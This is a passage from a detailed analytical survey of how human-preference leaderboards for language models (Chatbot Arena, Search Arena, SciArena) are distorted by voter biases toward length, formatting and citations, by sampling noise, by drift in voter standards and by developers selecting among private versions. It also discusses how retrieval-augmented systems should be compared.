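If a leaderboard is meant to show what people prefer, there is a case for letting style affect the rankings. A clear layout helps readers find what they need, and an answer that nobody can follow isn't much use even if it is accurate. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people remember and apply what they had read or watched. This benefit didn't come from misleading people, though the participants were learning from teaching materials rather than choosing between answers.

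Voters also seem to care whether a style suits the task. On Compar:IA, more code blocks raised the odds of winning by 13.1% on programming requests and lowered them by 6.1% on writing tasks, although the researchers sorted the tasks with a rough keyword method. On Chatbot Arena, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that many of these votes came from people who had asked the model to make fun of them. A correction that treated harshness as a fault would penalise models for following such requests.

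*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that to make an LLM judge match human preferences, one should correct only the ways it differs from people. Removing its preference for a feature that people also value could make the match worse.

This defence is stronger for layout than for length, because readers can see whether headings make an answer easier to use but not whether an extra paragraph is true. When length wins votes because it looks like thoroughness, or a confident tone makes errors harder to notice, voters may be getting less of what they wanted. The raw score doesn't separate these cases from those where style helps, and style control discounts them all at the same rate. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, since the gap between them shows how much a model's position depends on presentation.

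They also call for an experiment that shows people the same content with and without formatting. LMSYS proposed randomised trials of length and formatting in 2024. This kind of experiment could establish whether bold text itself wins votes. To find out whether those votes are mistakes, researchers would also have to test whether readers understood the formatted answers better.

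## Does collecting more votes cure the errors?

More votes help with errors that cancel out, such as those from voters who click at random and are as likely to help one model as the other. More votes don't help with errors that push many voters the same way, such as a preference for long answers, which consistently favors the wordier model.

### Random error and shared error

Suppose model A would win a share p of the votes if everyone judged carefully, but a fraction r of voters click at random. Half of the random votes go to A, so its share becomes

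(1 − r)p + r/2

If A would win 60% of the votes with no random clicking (p), and 10% of voters click at random (r), A gets 59%. On Arena's scale, its lead falls from about 70 points to 63. A keeps its majority unless everybody clicks at random, so a large enough sample will put the two models in the right order. Confirming the smaller lead takes about a quarter more votes than if nobody clicked at random. If half the voters did, it would take about four times as many.

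Random votes shrink large leads the most. If 10% of votes were random, a 400-point lead would shrink to about 327 points. The scores move closer together, but the models stay in the same order if they face similar opponents.

Suppose careful judges would prefer A 55% of the time, but voters as a group lean 8 percentage points toward B, perhaps because B writes longer answers. A then gets 47% of the votes. The table shows the typical 95% confidence interval for A's share in this case and in a second case where 10% of voters click at random but nobody leans toward either model.

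| Votes | 10% of votes are random | Voters lean 8 points toward B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44.7% to 64.3% | 37.2% to 56.8% |
| 1,000 | 51.4% to 57.6% | 43.9% to 50.1% |
| 10,000 | 53.5% to 55.5% | 46.0% to 48.0% |
| 100,000 | 54.2% to 54.8% | 46.7% to 47.3% |

With 100 votes, the interval in the last column is wide enough to include the correct figure, 55%. With 100,000, the standard error is only about 0.16 points, and the interval wrongly rules out A being better. In this example, the standard error equals the 8-point lean at about 39 votes. With more votes than that, the lean is the larger error.

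Voters may overlook factual errors at random, or many may overlook the same ones. If two models make equally many errors and voters miss them equally often, the effects cancel out. But if model A is more accurate than model B, A loses part of its advantage when voters miss errors, and adding more voters of the same kind won't restore it. The problem is worse if B also sounds more confident, since crowdworkers missed the most errors in assertive texts. LMSYS did not report how often errors its crowd voters overlooked favoured one model over the other.

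The confidence intervals on a leaderboard cover only sampling error, which is how much a score would change if similar people voted again on similar prompts. LMSYS checked its intervals by inventing true scores, generating votes from them with the Bradley-Terry formula, and counting how often the intervals contained the true scores. The intervals contained them about as often as they should. But the simulated voters had no shared bias, so the check doesn't show that the intervals contain the scores careful judges would give.

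### How few votes can change a ranking?

Zhao, Rush and Goyal tested how random voting affects a real ranking by replacing 10% of about 55,000 public Arena votes on 64 models with random ones. Of the three models they followed, Llama-2-13b rose from 39th place to 34th, Mistral-7b fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b stayed 21st.

These moves look like chance, because one model rose while another fell, and Llama-2-13b had dropped two places instead of rising with 5% random votes. The three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the battles, or roughly 1,900 each at most. Replacing a tenth of 1,900 votes typically shifts a score by about 4 points by chance, which can move a model past several neighbours if their scores are close. Models on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026 had about 43,000 votes each on average, and replacing a tenth of those would typically shift a score by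 less than one point by chance.

More votes fix this problem, at least for models that get a fair share of them. The fraction of votes that are random is unknown, and Zhao, Rush and Goyal found no studies of how Arena's average user behaves.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a ranking. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the score gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and refits the scores to confirm that the order has changed. Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to swap first and second place.

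Both votes were upsets in which GPT-4-1106-preview, ranked second, lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets have a large effect because a vote affects a score more when the result is further from the formula's prediction. If the formula gave a model a 95% chance of winning and it lost, the result differs from the prediction by 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a loss in an even contest.

The result is less alarming than it sounds because the top two models were successive previews of GPT-4 Turbo with nearly equal scores, so their order meant little. Sports rankings can also be fragile, even though they don't depend on voters' taste. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed which team ranked first.

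Arena also publishes ranks that allow for uncertainty, in which a model ranks below another only if their confidence intervals don't overlap. Huang, Shen and colleagues still changed which models shared first place by removing 29 votes, but they had to choose those votes deliberately. When they removed a random 1% of votes, or about 575, the top model by score kept its place in 77 of 100 trials.

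The top ranking on MT-bench, a test with 80 prepared questions and expert raters, was much harder to change. Putting a different model first required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Expert judgement and better questions may have helped, but MT-bench covered only six models, and wider gaps between their scores could also explain the difference.

Collecting more votes doesn't widen the gap between two models, so it doesn't increase the percentage of votes that someone would have to remove to reverse their ranking. A sample ten times as large requires about ten times as many removals, which is the same fraction. The extra votes can still show that a small gap is real.

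A site shouldn't delete votes just because they are surprising. Weak models sometimes write the better answer, so removing every upset would exaggerate the stronger models' leads. Deliberately rigged votes all favour the same model, so more honest votes dilute their effect without eliminating it.

### Voters become harder to please

Voters' standards can also change, so an answer of the same quality may later get a different verdict. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for this in Arena's public voting records from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed.

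For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The share of votes rejecting both answers still rose by between 1.57 and 1.63 points a month when the researchers controlled for language, difficulty and other measured features, so harder prompts probably don't explain the rise. Among voters seen over at least a month, whom the researchers identified by network address, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. People who arrived later were also more likely to reject both answers in their first recorded vote.

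The most likely explanation is that people came to expect more as better models appeared. They may have raised their standards, or started reading more closely and noticing more faults. The votes don't show which, and the records contain no prompts or answers, so the controls could have missed some change in the questions.

Comparisons between the two answers were steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. The 95% interval for its total change over about seven months ran from −1.9 to +1.9 points, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points, but the data from that year had far fewer votes and covered a small set of early models.

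Even with over a million votes, the estimate of the monthly rise was less precise than it might seem. Its standard error was 0.07 points when Chen, Zheng and Zhu allowed only for similarities among votes on the same pair, but 0.18 when they also allowed for events that affect everyone in the same week, such as a change to the site. Cutting the sample to about a seventh of its size should increase the standard error by about as much. Weekly events should matter less when comparing two models in the same week, since they affect both models.

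The drift can still affect Bradley-Terry scores if the site counts "both are bad" as a tie. These votes then have the same effect as random ones, because each gives half a win to each model. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of the other votes. As the share of "both are bad" votes rises from 15.5% to 23.3%, the stronger model's lead shrinks from about 101 points to 91, although neither model has changed.

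Chen, Zheng and Zhu removed most of the drift from the "both are bad" votes for 18 unchanged models with many votes. For each model, they measured the monthly change in the share of "both are bad" votes on pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that change from the results for its own pairs. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse, with an average rise in "both are bad" votes of 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month.

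The correction works because the drift affected all the models in much the same way. It would not remove a preference for long answers, because that preference helps some models more than others. A site might also want to keep some of the drift, because people's needs may really have grown. Chen, Zheng and Zhu therefore recommend reporting the raw and corrected figures side by side.

Without a fixed reference, the raw figures can badly mislead readers about whether models have improved. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, yet the share of "both are bad" votes across all battles rose slightly between those months, from 19.4% to 20.6%.

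### Picking the best of many attempts

Scores can also be too high because developers choose which ones to publish. Every measured score reflects both a model's underlying strength and some luck. If a developer tests many versions and releases only the one with the highest score, luck probably raised that score above the model's true strength.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling the site they were the same. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between.

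Arena replied that the two confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who could publish only the higher score would benefit from the noise.

The dispute is mainly about how large the benefit is. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that these figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how widely the versions' scores would vary. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

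A rough calculation supports Arena's estimate if the versions are equally good. With 3,000 votes, about a third of them ties, a score has a standard error of about 5.1 points. The highest of 50 such scores will, on average, be about 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 11 points. That is far less than 100 points, but a large part of the 26-point gap between first and tenth place on the text leaderboard.

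New votes reduce this gain because the winning version's luck in the earlier votes doesn't carry over to them. Arena promised that if a developer tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes after release. If the site pools those votes with 3,000 earlier ones, an 11-point gain shrinks to about 7 points, and it keeps shrinking as more votes arrive.

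If the versions really differ, the one with the highest score is probably better at winning votes, and new votes will confirm it. Arena sees this as the benefit of private testing. But new votes will also favor a version that wins because its answers are longer or more confident, so testing many versions lets developers find and exploit whatever errors the voters share.

Singh and colleagues also found that the site showed some companies' models much more often than others. Between January and March 2025, the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for Reka, a small startup. Arena said it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. Showing a model more often makes its Bradley-Terry score more precise and gives its developer more prompts to learn from, but does not by itself raise the score.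 Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data.

The Leaderboard Illusion tested the value of Arena data by training a model on different mixtures of examples. Increasing the share of Arena examples from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that an LLM judge scores this test, so the result doesn't show that human voters would prefer the model.

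A later experiment, *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), did use human votes. Ten AI agents each trained a language model, and visitors compared the results. Each agent then received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten models improved relative to a reference model from NVIDIA, even with style control, and the median gain was 28 points. Scores on standard tests hardly improved, and changes in them had no clear relation to changes in human ratings.

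The experiment had no comparison group that trained for three more days without the votes, so the votes may not have caused all of the gain. Some of the gain may also reflect real improvements that the tests don't measure. The median length of answers from the model that gained most rose from 61 tokens to 508, and many of its original answers may have been too brief.

Both sides of the dispute over "The Leaderboard Illusion" had a stake in the outcome. Most of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and Arena was defending its own rankings. Their figures are sometimes closer than they seem. Arena complained that the paper put open models' share of the data at only 8.8%, and said the correct figure was 40.9%. But the paper counted fully open-source models separately from those whose developers release only the trained weights, and the two categories together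 come to 38.6%.

### Can a site screen out bad votes?

LMSYS developed a test for users who vote strangely. It compares each vote with earlier votes on the same two models and calculates a p-value, which is small if few earlier voters gave a similar verdict. One unusual vote proves nothing, so the test combines a user's p-values:

M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Many small p-values make M large, and the test flags the user if M passes a threshold at any of five randomly chosen points in their first 100 votes. The random timing makes it harder for someone to behave well only when their votes are being checked.

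LMSYS tried this on 25 users whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless and 25 who seemed normal. It flagged 14 users, 13 of them from the first group. It missed the other 12 in that group, who according to LMSYS did not always behave abnormally.

On the live site, where far fewer than half of users should be abnormal, a larger share of the users the test flags would probably be normal. If 5% of users were abnormal and the error rates stayed the same, only about 41% of flagged users would be abnormal. This estimate is rough because it depends on a single false alarm among 25 normal users.

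A more serious limitation is that the test treats earlier votes as the standard, so it can identify voters who differ from the crowd but not mistakes the crowd shares. If most voters reward confident errors, a voter who checks facts will look more unusual than one who doesn't.

Another approach, used in *RSI Arena*, is to count a vote only if the voter had enough time to read both answers. *RSI Arena* also excluded everyone whose votes mostly failed this check, and removed noisy votes and votes by the organisers. This left 1,291 of 1,685 votes (77%) in the first round and 1,319 of 1,444 (91%) in the second.

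As attention checks, the site also included some battles in which one answer was off-topic. Voters passed 100 of 102 checks in the first round and 161 of 167 in the second. That is good evidence that most voters looked at the answers, but an off-topic answer is much easier to notice than a wrong date. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers spotted misplaced answers but missed most factual errors.

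The screening also didn't remove the preference for length. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes in the first round. NVIDIA's model led the best agent-trained model by 21 points without style control, but the two were practically tied with it. Someone can read both answers carefully and still prefer the longer one, sometimes for good reason.

A site could give more weight to reliable voters instead of deleting votes. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) used a method that starts with several people's verdicts on each comparison. It estimates which verdict is right for each comparison, scores each person by how often they agreed with those estimates, and then estimates the right verdicts again with more weight on the people who scored well. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

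They used the weighted verdicts to train language models, with mostly modest gains. One small Llama model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, while the rate for a Qwen model trained the same way fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Gains were much larger in a few settings, especially where ordinary training had gone badly. These results concern training, so they don't show that weighting voters would make a leaderboard more accurate.

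The method would also be hard to use on Arena, where each text comparison gets only one vote. Crowd-BT, a version of the Bradley-Terry model from 2013 that *Who can we trust?* (2026) tested on LLM judges, avoids this problem by giving each voter k a reliability, η:

P(k picks i over j) = η × P(i beats j) + (1 − η) × P(j beats i)

A voter with η = 1 follows the usual formula, and one with η = 0.5 chooses at random. The model can estimate η without a second vote on any pair, but only if the person has voted on many different pairs. In the records that Chen, Zheng and Zhu used, about 492,000 voters cast 1.8 million votes, an average of fewer than four each. Huang, Zong and colleagues found that their reliability estimates were unstable for people who had judged only a few comparisons.

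Both methods infer reliability from agreement with other people, so they can reward a shared error. Suppose nine raters always choose the longer answer and a tenth checks the facts. If the longer answer is correct in 70 of 100 comparisons, the tenth rater disagrees with the others in the remaining 30. The methods would then give the nine nearly perfect scores and the tenth about 70%, although only the tenth was right every time.

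Finding a shared error requires judgements from outside the crowd. Suppose careful raters re-judge a random 1,000 of the 100,000 comparisons in the earlier example and disagree with the crowd on a quarter of them. The standard error of the estimated lean is then about √(0.25 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a lean of 8 points. Correcting the crowd's 47% would give A about 55%, with a margin of error of roughly 3 points. At four minutes per comparison, the checking would take about 67 hours. It would help most with errors that careful raters can settle, such as a wrong date or faulty code, and least with matters of taste.

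## What do people reward when answers cite sources?

Citations should help voters judge an answer if they open the sources and check its claims. But voters can also see how many citations an answer has without opening any of them. If they stop there, citations will help an answer win whether or not the cited pages support it.

### Search Arena

In March 2025 the Chatbot Arena team added a tab for models that can search the web. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed the tab's first seven weeks, when about 11,650 users in 136 countries held 24,069 conversations and cast 12,652 votes. The 13 models came from Perplexity, Google and OpenAI, though the paper's appendix lists only 12. Voters had the usual four buttons and could click the links in each answer before choosing.

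GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, labeled only 19.3% of the prompts as simple factual lookups. Most of the others asked for an analysis, a recommendation, a summary of several sources, an explanation or practical guidance. A reader can use a cited page to confirm when the *Mona Lisa* was painted, but not to determine which laptop is best for a given budget.

Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons to check that the original voters weren't choosing at random. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This corresponds to a kappa of 0.36 if the experts and voters each chose the left and right answers about equally often.

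### More citations, more wins

Miroyan and colleagues then added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model, as style control does. The last column of the table converts each coefficient into the chance that an answer wins if it leads by one standard deviation in that feature and the contest is otherwise even.

| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
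| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations to technology and coding sites | 0.073 | 52% |
| Citations to blogs and community sites | 0.061 | 52% |
| Citations to social media | 0.057 | 51% |
| Citations to Wikipedia | −0.071 | 48% |

Longer answers have room for more citations, so length could explain the result in the second row. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, put length and number of citations into one formula and found that each was still associated with winning. However, the formula does not account for which model wrote each answer, so part of the association with citations may come from popular models that happen to cite a lot.

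More citations can also reflect a better search. Perplexity's Sonar Pro won 63.9% of the time when set to use more search results and 57.6% at its default setting. With more search results, it also cited more sources and wrote longer answers, so voters may have been rewarding the extra information. The link between citations and votes was strongest for requests for analysis, and Miroyan and colleagues found no significant link for practical guidance, such as how to fix a bug. People who want instructions may care more about whether the steps look usable than about where they came from.

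The type of source mattered much less than the number of citations. Miroyan and colleagues suggest two reasons why answers citing Wikipedia lost more often: its articles tend to be long and broad, and they can be out of date on current events. In one example, a user who asked about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's sports pages and had newer information to one that cited Wikipedia. That voter may have been judging the information rather than the source.

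Yang looked more closely at news sources, which made up 9% of the 366,087 citations. In the 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news and the voter picked a winner, neither the political leaning of the outlets nor their quality ratings were significantly associated with the vote. Voters may have paid no attention to the outlets, or the outlets may have differed too little in quality to affect the vote. Depending on the company, 90% to 96% of the news sources with a quality rating counted as high quality.

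In the same 1,534 comparisons, the number of citations was no longer significant either, although length was significant. The smaller sample may explain this. It may also be that having some citations helps an answer, but adding more to one that already has several does little.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compares six models and finds no clear relationship between how often they cite sources and how accurate they are. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate (84.7%) but the third-highest accuracy (93.7%), while GPT-5 had the second-highest citation rate (97.8%) but ranked fifth for accuracy (85.0%). The rank correlation was 0.31, which is indistinguishable from zero with only six models. The comparison therefore doesn't support counting citations as a shortcut for judging accuracy.

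### Do voters notice whether a citation supports the claim?

The most striking result from Search Arena concerns citations that don't support the claims attached to them. Miroyan and colleagues took about 800 conversations, roughly 100 for each of eight kinds of request. They collected the text of the cited pages, dropping cases where they couldn't, which left over 20,000 pages from 780 conversations.

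Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, then split each answer into pairs of one claim and the address of the page cited for it. For each pair, Gemini read the page and labelled it as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. The researchers counted the three labels in each answer and added the differences between the two answers' counts to the Bradley-Terry model.

Voters appeared to reward irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. An answer one standard deviation ahead in either type would win about 57% of the time against an otherwise equal answer. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

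Equal coefficients don't show that one supporting citation adds as much to an answer's score as one irrelevant citation, because these coefficients describe a lead of one standard deviation, not one citation. If two answers typically differed by four supporting citations and two irrelevant ones, each supporting citation would add about 0.07 to the score, and each irrelevant one about 0.14.

The labels are also rough. Gemini was instructed to use "irrelevant" for pages completely irrelevant to the claim, so a page on the right subject that doesn't quite state the claim fits none of the three labels. When Miroyan and colleagues inspected the citations labelled irrelevant, they found loosely related sources, claims that went slightly beyond the page, and invented connections. Some of these pages could still have been useful to the reader. Human experts checked a subset of the labels, but the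 paper reports no error rate. If Gemini often confused supporting and irrelevant pages, the two coefficients would be closer together than they should be.

The researchers describe their findings as correlations. They do not mention holding answer length constant in this analysis, and a longer answer has room for more citations of every kind. The result for contradicting citations is the hardest to interpret, because such citations may have been too rare to produce a clear effect even if voters disliked them.

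### Do people want the search or the citations?

Miroyan and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without web search against the models on Search Arena. The search models won 126 of the 315 battles, Gemini won 90, and 99 were ties. The gap between the wins is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). With search, Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the two strongest models on the site.

Gemini could have lost because its information was out of date or because its answers had no citations. A second test helps separate these explanations. On the ordinary text site, the researchers matched Gemini with search against Gemini without it and hid the citations from voters. The search version won 143 battles and lost 156, with 245 ties, so there was no clear difference overall. On factual lookups, though, voters preferred the version with search (p = 0.012).

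This suggests that people reward what a search adds to a factual answer, even when they see no sources. The evidence is only moderately strong, because the researchers compared the two versions on several kinds of request, and the search version could have done better on one kind by chance.

### How often do people open the sources?

Voters can only tell a supporting citation from an irrelevant one if they read the cited page or already know the answer. Miroyan and colleagues give no figures on how often Search Arena's voters opened links, but people rarely open them in other settings.

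The largest study concerns AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a results page had a summary, people clicked on a source cited in it in about 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. The 1% is probably a slight underestimate, because the researchers counted only the next page a person visited and only the first three sources. Someone looking up a minor fact also has less reason to check the sources than someone comparing two answers.

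People who have to evaluate an answer check its references more often, but still not much. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references.

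When so few people check the sources, whether citations support an answer's claims can have only a small effect on the vote. Suppose two answers look equally good, but only one has citations that support its claims. If 10% of voters open the sources and always choose the supported answer, while the rest split evenly, the supported answer wins 55% of the votes, a lead of about 35 points on Arena's scale.

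Page layout can change how much people look at sources. In *Seeing to Think* (2026), 372 participants wrote essays with an AI system that displayed its sources in one of four ways. Participants in each group saw about 26 citations on average. They moved the mouse over an average of 33 source cards when the sources were in a sidebar and 26 when they were below the answer. Both averages were significantly higher than in the groups that had to hover over a citation or expand a list to see the sources. A voting site could probably get more people to look at sources by keeping them in view.

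Practice may also lead people to check sources more. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) examined 258,935 queries to two tools for finding and summarising research. In one of them, clicking a citation opens a card with the passage that supports the claim. People engaged more with the supporting evidence as they gained experience. Researchers writing a literature review have good reason to look at this evidence, because they may have to defend the claims themselves.

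### What happens when researchers change the citations?

Search Arena can't show that citations themselves win votes, because answers with more citations also differ in other ways. Experiments avoid this problem by changing the citations and keeping the text the same, but most measure trust in a single answer rather than a choice between two.

The largest study, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. Adding reference links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Broken, invalid or invented links had the same effect as valid ones. This is strong evidence that citations can raise trust even when they don't support the answer.

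In a smaller experiment, people did respond to the quality of the citations. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 participants ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. They randomly gave each person answers with zero, one or five citations. Some got relevant citations, and others got citations taken from earlier participants' questions.

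People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations didn't increase trust more than one did. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. People checked the web address behind a citation on only about 10% of answers (193 of 1,976), and those who checked tended to trust the answer less. Checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they already had doubts. When people checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than if it had no citations.

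The two experiments may have produced different results for bad citations because they used different kinds. A link taken from another question often looks wrong at a glance, while an invented link can look right until someone clicks on it. If so, people notice citations that are visibly off-topic and miss plausible ones, as they do with factual errors.

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, used pairs of answers, which is closer to a head-to-head vote. One answer in each pair drew on relevant passages, while the other covered only part of the topic or had no source documents. Crowdworkers first read only the answers and chose the one they trusted more. They then judged the same pair again with an explanation of each answer's quality, which might list the supporting passages, link each claim to its source or name the topics the answer had missed.

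The crowdworkers favoured the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons before they saw the explanations and in 165 afterwards. Their comments suggest that sources often determined their choice on factual questions but not on matters of taste. One person wrote, "Sources are not needed for subjective questions."

These figures probably overstate the effect of ordinary citations. The explanations stated explicitly when an answer had no traceable source, which no normal answer does. Everyone saw the version without explanations first, so some people may have changed their choice because they thought they were supposed to. Only 21 people took part, and six of them made 180 of the 300 judgements.

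People who become more doubtful after seeing the evidence may not act on their doubts. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that matches each claim in an answer about research to the evidence for it. The 26 participants trusted the language model less with this interface than with a standard one, but their reliance on its answers did not change significantly. Some made few edits in the time they had. With so few people, the study could also have missed a modest change.

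### Researchers prefer fewer but more varied citations

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, August 2026) found that expert votes followed a different pattern from Search Arena's. The team analysed 12,249 votes by researchers on SciArena and 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a collection of scientific questions whose annotators had or were working towards PhDs. They kept only comparisons in which the judge picked a winner and, on SciArena, both answers cited at least one source.

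They measured both the number of citations and their variety. Variety is high when an answer spreads its citations over many sources and low when it keeps returning to a few. The formula is

variety = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. If an answer cites four papers once each, every share is 1/4 and the variety is 2. If it cites the same four papers twice each, it has eight citations but the variety is still 2. Eight papers cited once each give a variety of 3.

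The next table shows how much an answer's chance of winning changed, in percentage points, when it was one standard deviation above its opponent on one feature and equal on the others. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of citations | +1.8 (0.1 to 3.5) | +11.7 (5.3 to 18.0) |
| Number of citations | −3.5 (−5.3 to −1.8) | −6.5 (−12.9 to −0.1) |
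| Citations that don't match the reference list | not measured | −10.1 (−17.0 to −3.2) |
| Age of cited papers | +0.7 (−0.3 to 1.7) | not measured |
| Length | −1.2 (−3.4 to 1.0) | +21.4 (13.9 to 29.0) |
| Content missing from the other answer | +4.2 (1.0 to 7.4) | −0.2 (−8.7 to 8.2) |

In both collections, judges preferred answers with fewer but more varied citations. On ResearchQA, they also penalised answers in which a numbered citation had no entry in the reference list or the text never cited a listed entry. Judges can spot these mismatches without opening a source, so the penalty doesn't show that they checked whether the sources supported the claims.

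The SciArena effects are small, but the evidence for them is more convincing than ResearchQA's. SciArena covers 23 models, and Hou and colleagues allowed for differences between models, subjects and types of question. All 169 ResearchQA comparisons are between the same two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the analysis has no separate term for which model wrote the answer. If people preferred one model for some other reason, the analysis would attribute part of that preference to the model's citation habits and the usual length of its answers. This might help explain why the ResearchQA effects are so much larger.

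Hou and colleagues also gave the pairs to four LLM judges, which could not open the sources. These judges also favored varied citations, but did not penalize mismatched ones as strongly as the annotators did. In a further test, the researchers introduced errors into one answer's reference list without changing its text. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles made the judges 6 to 20 percentage points less likely to choose that answer. Swapping the web addresses between references, which would send a reader to the wrong papers, reduced the likelihood by only 2 to 4 points. The judges reacted to how the references looked without checking the sources.

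### Why do the results differ?

The results differ from Search Arena's partly because the two studies measure citations differently. When the variety of sources stays the same, extra citations mostly repeat sources the answer has already used, like the four papers cited twice each. The researchers who voted in SciArena may have disliked that repetition rather than the use of more sources. Search Arena did not separate the two, so the effect it reports for citation count also includes any benefit from citing a wider range of sources.

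When the two effects are added, an answer that leads by one standard deviation in both number and variety of citations loses about 2 points on SciArena and gains about 5 on ResearchQA. These sums are imprecise, but they suggest that the experts did not strongly object to answers that cite many different papers.

The choice of comparisons could matter as well. Hou and colleagues left out SciArena battles in which either answer had no citations, so their results can't show whether having citations is better than having none. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, the first citation raised trust and four more made no significant difference. If votes work the same way, the benefit from citations in Search Arena could come mostly from comparisons involving answers with few or none, while SciArena would show only the drawback of repetition.

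Voters on Search Arena could open the sources too, so access alone does not explain the difference. The researchers may have opened more of them or already known the papers, but neither analysis includes records of what people read.

The two sites also differ in how answers get their sources. SciArena gives both models the same passages, so a model cannot gain more citations by finding more evidence. On Search Arena, each model runs its own search, and an answer with more citations may contain more information. This would explain a positive effect on one site and not the other even if both groups of voters had the same tastes.

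The effect of citations could also depend on the subject. Five citations after every sentence make a scientific answer hard to read, and a researcher may see them as padding, while someone comparing products may welcome links to several reviews. Search Arena found that the effect varies with the kind of request.

Researchers could settle some of this with the data that Search Arena and SciArena have released. They could apply the same measures of number, variety and length to both, and compare scientific questions on Search Arena with the rest. If the difference between the two arenas disappeared, the voters' expertise would not be needed to explain it. If it remained, researchers still could not distinguish the effect of expertise from that of shared passages, because SciArena's votes involve both and Search Arena's generally involve neither. Separating the two effects would require crowd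 voters to judge the same pairs of answers as SciArena's researchers.

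## How should two retrieval-augmented systems be compared?

The quality of a retrieval-augmented system's answer depends on which documents the search finds and how the language model uses them. In an ordinary head-to-head vote, people see only the finished answers, perhaps with some links. When an answer loses, the vote doesn't show whether the search missed the right document or the model misread it, which are faults that need different fixes.

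Suppose a law firm is choosing a model for an assistant that searches the firm's own library. A lawyer asks whether a federal court must accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The search returns a 2019 guide that says courts must. Model A repeats this and cites the guide. Model B ignores the guide and answers from its training that courts no longer have to. B is right, because the US Supreme Court ended that rule in 2024, as *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) mentions. Which answer is better depends on what the firm asks its raters to judge.

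| Question for the rater | Better answer |
|---|---|
| Does the retrieved guide support the answer? | A |
| Did the model keep to the documents, as instructed? | A |
| Is the answer correct today? | B |
| Which answer do you prefer? | Depends on whether the rater knows about the 2024 ruling |

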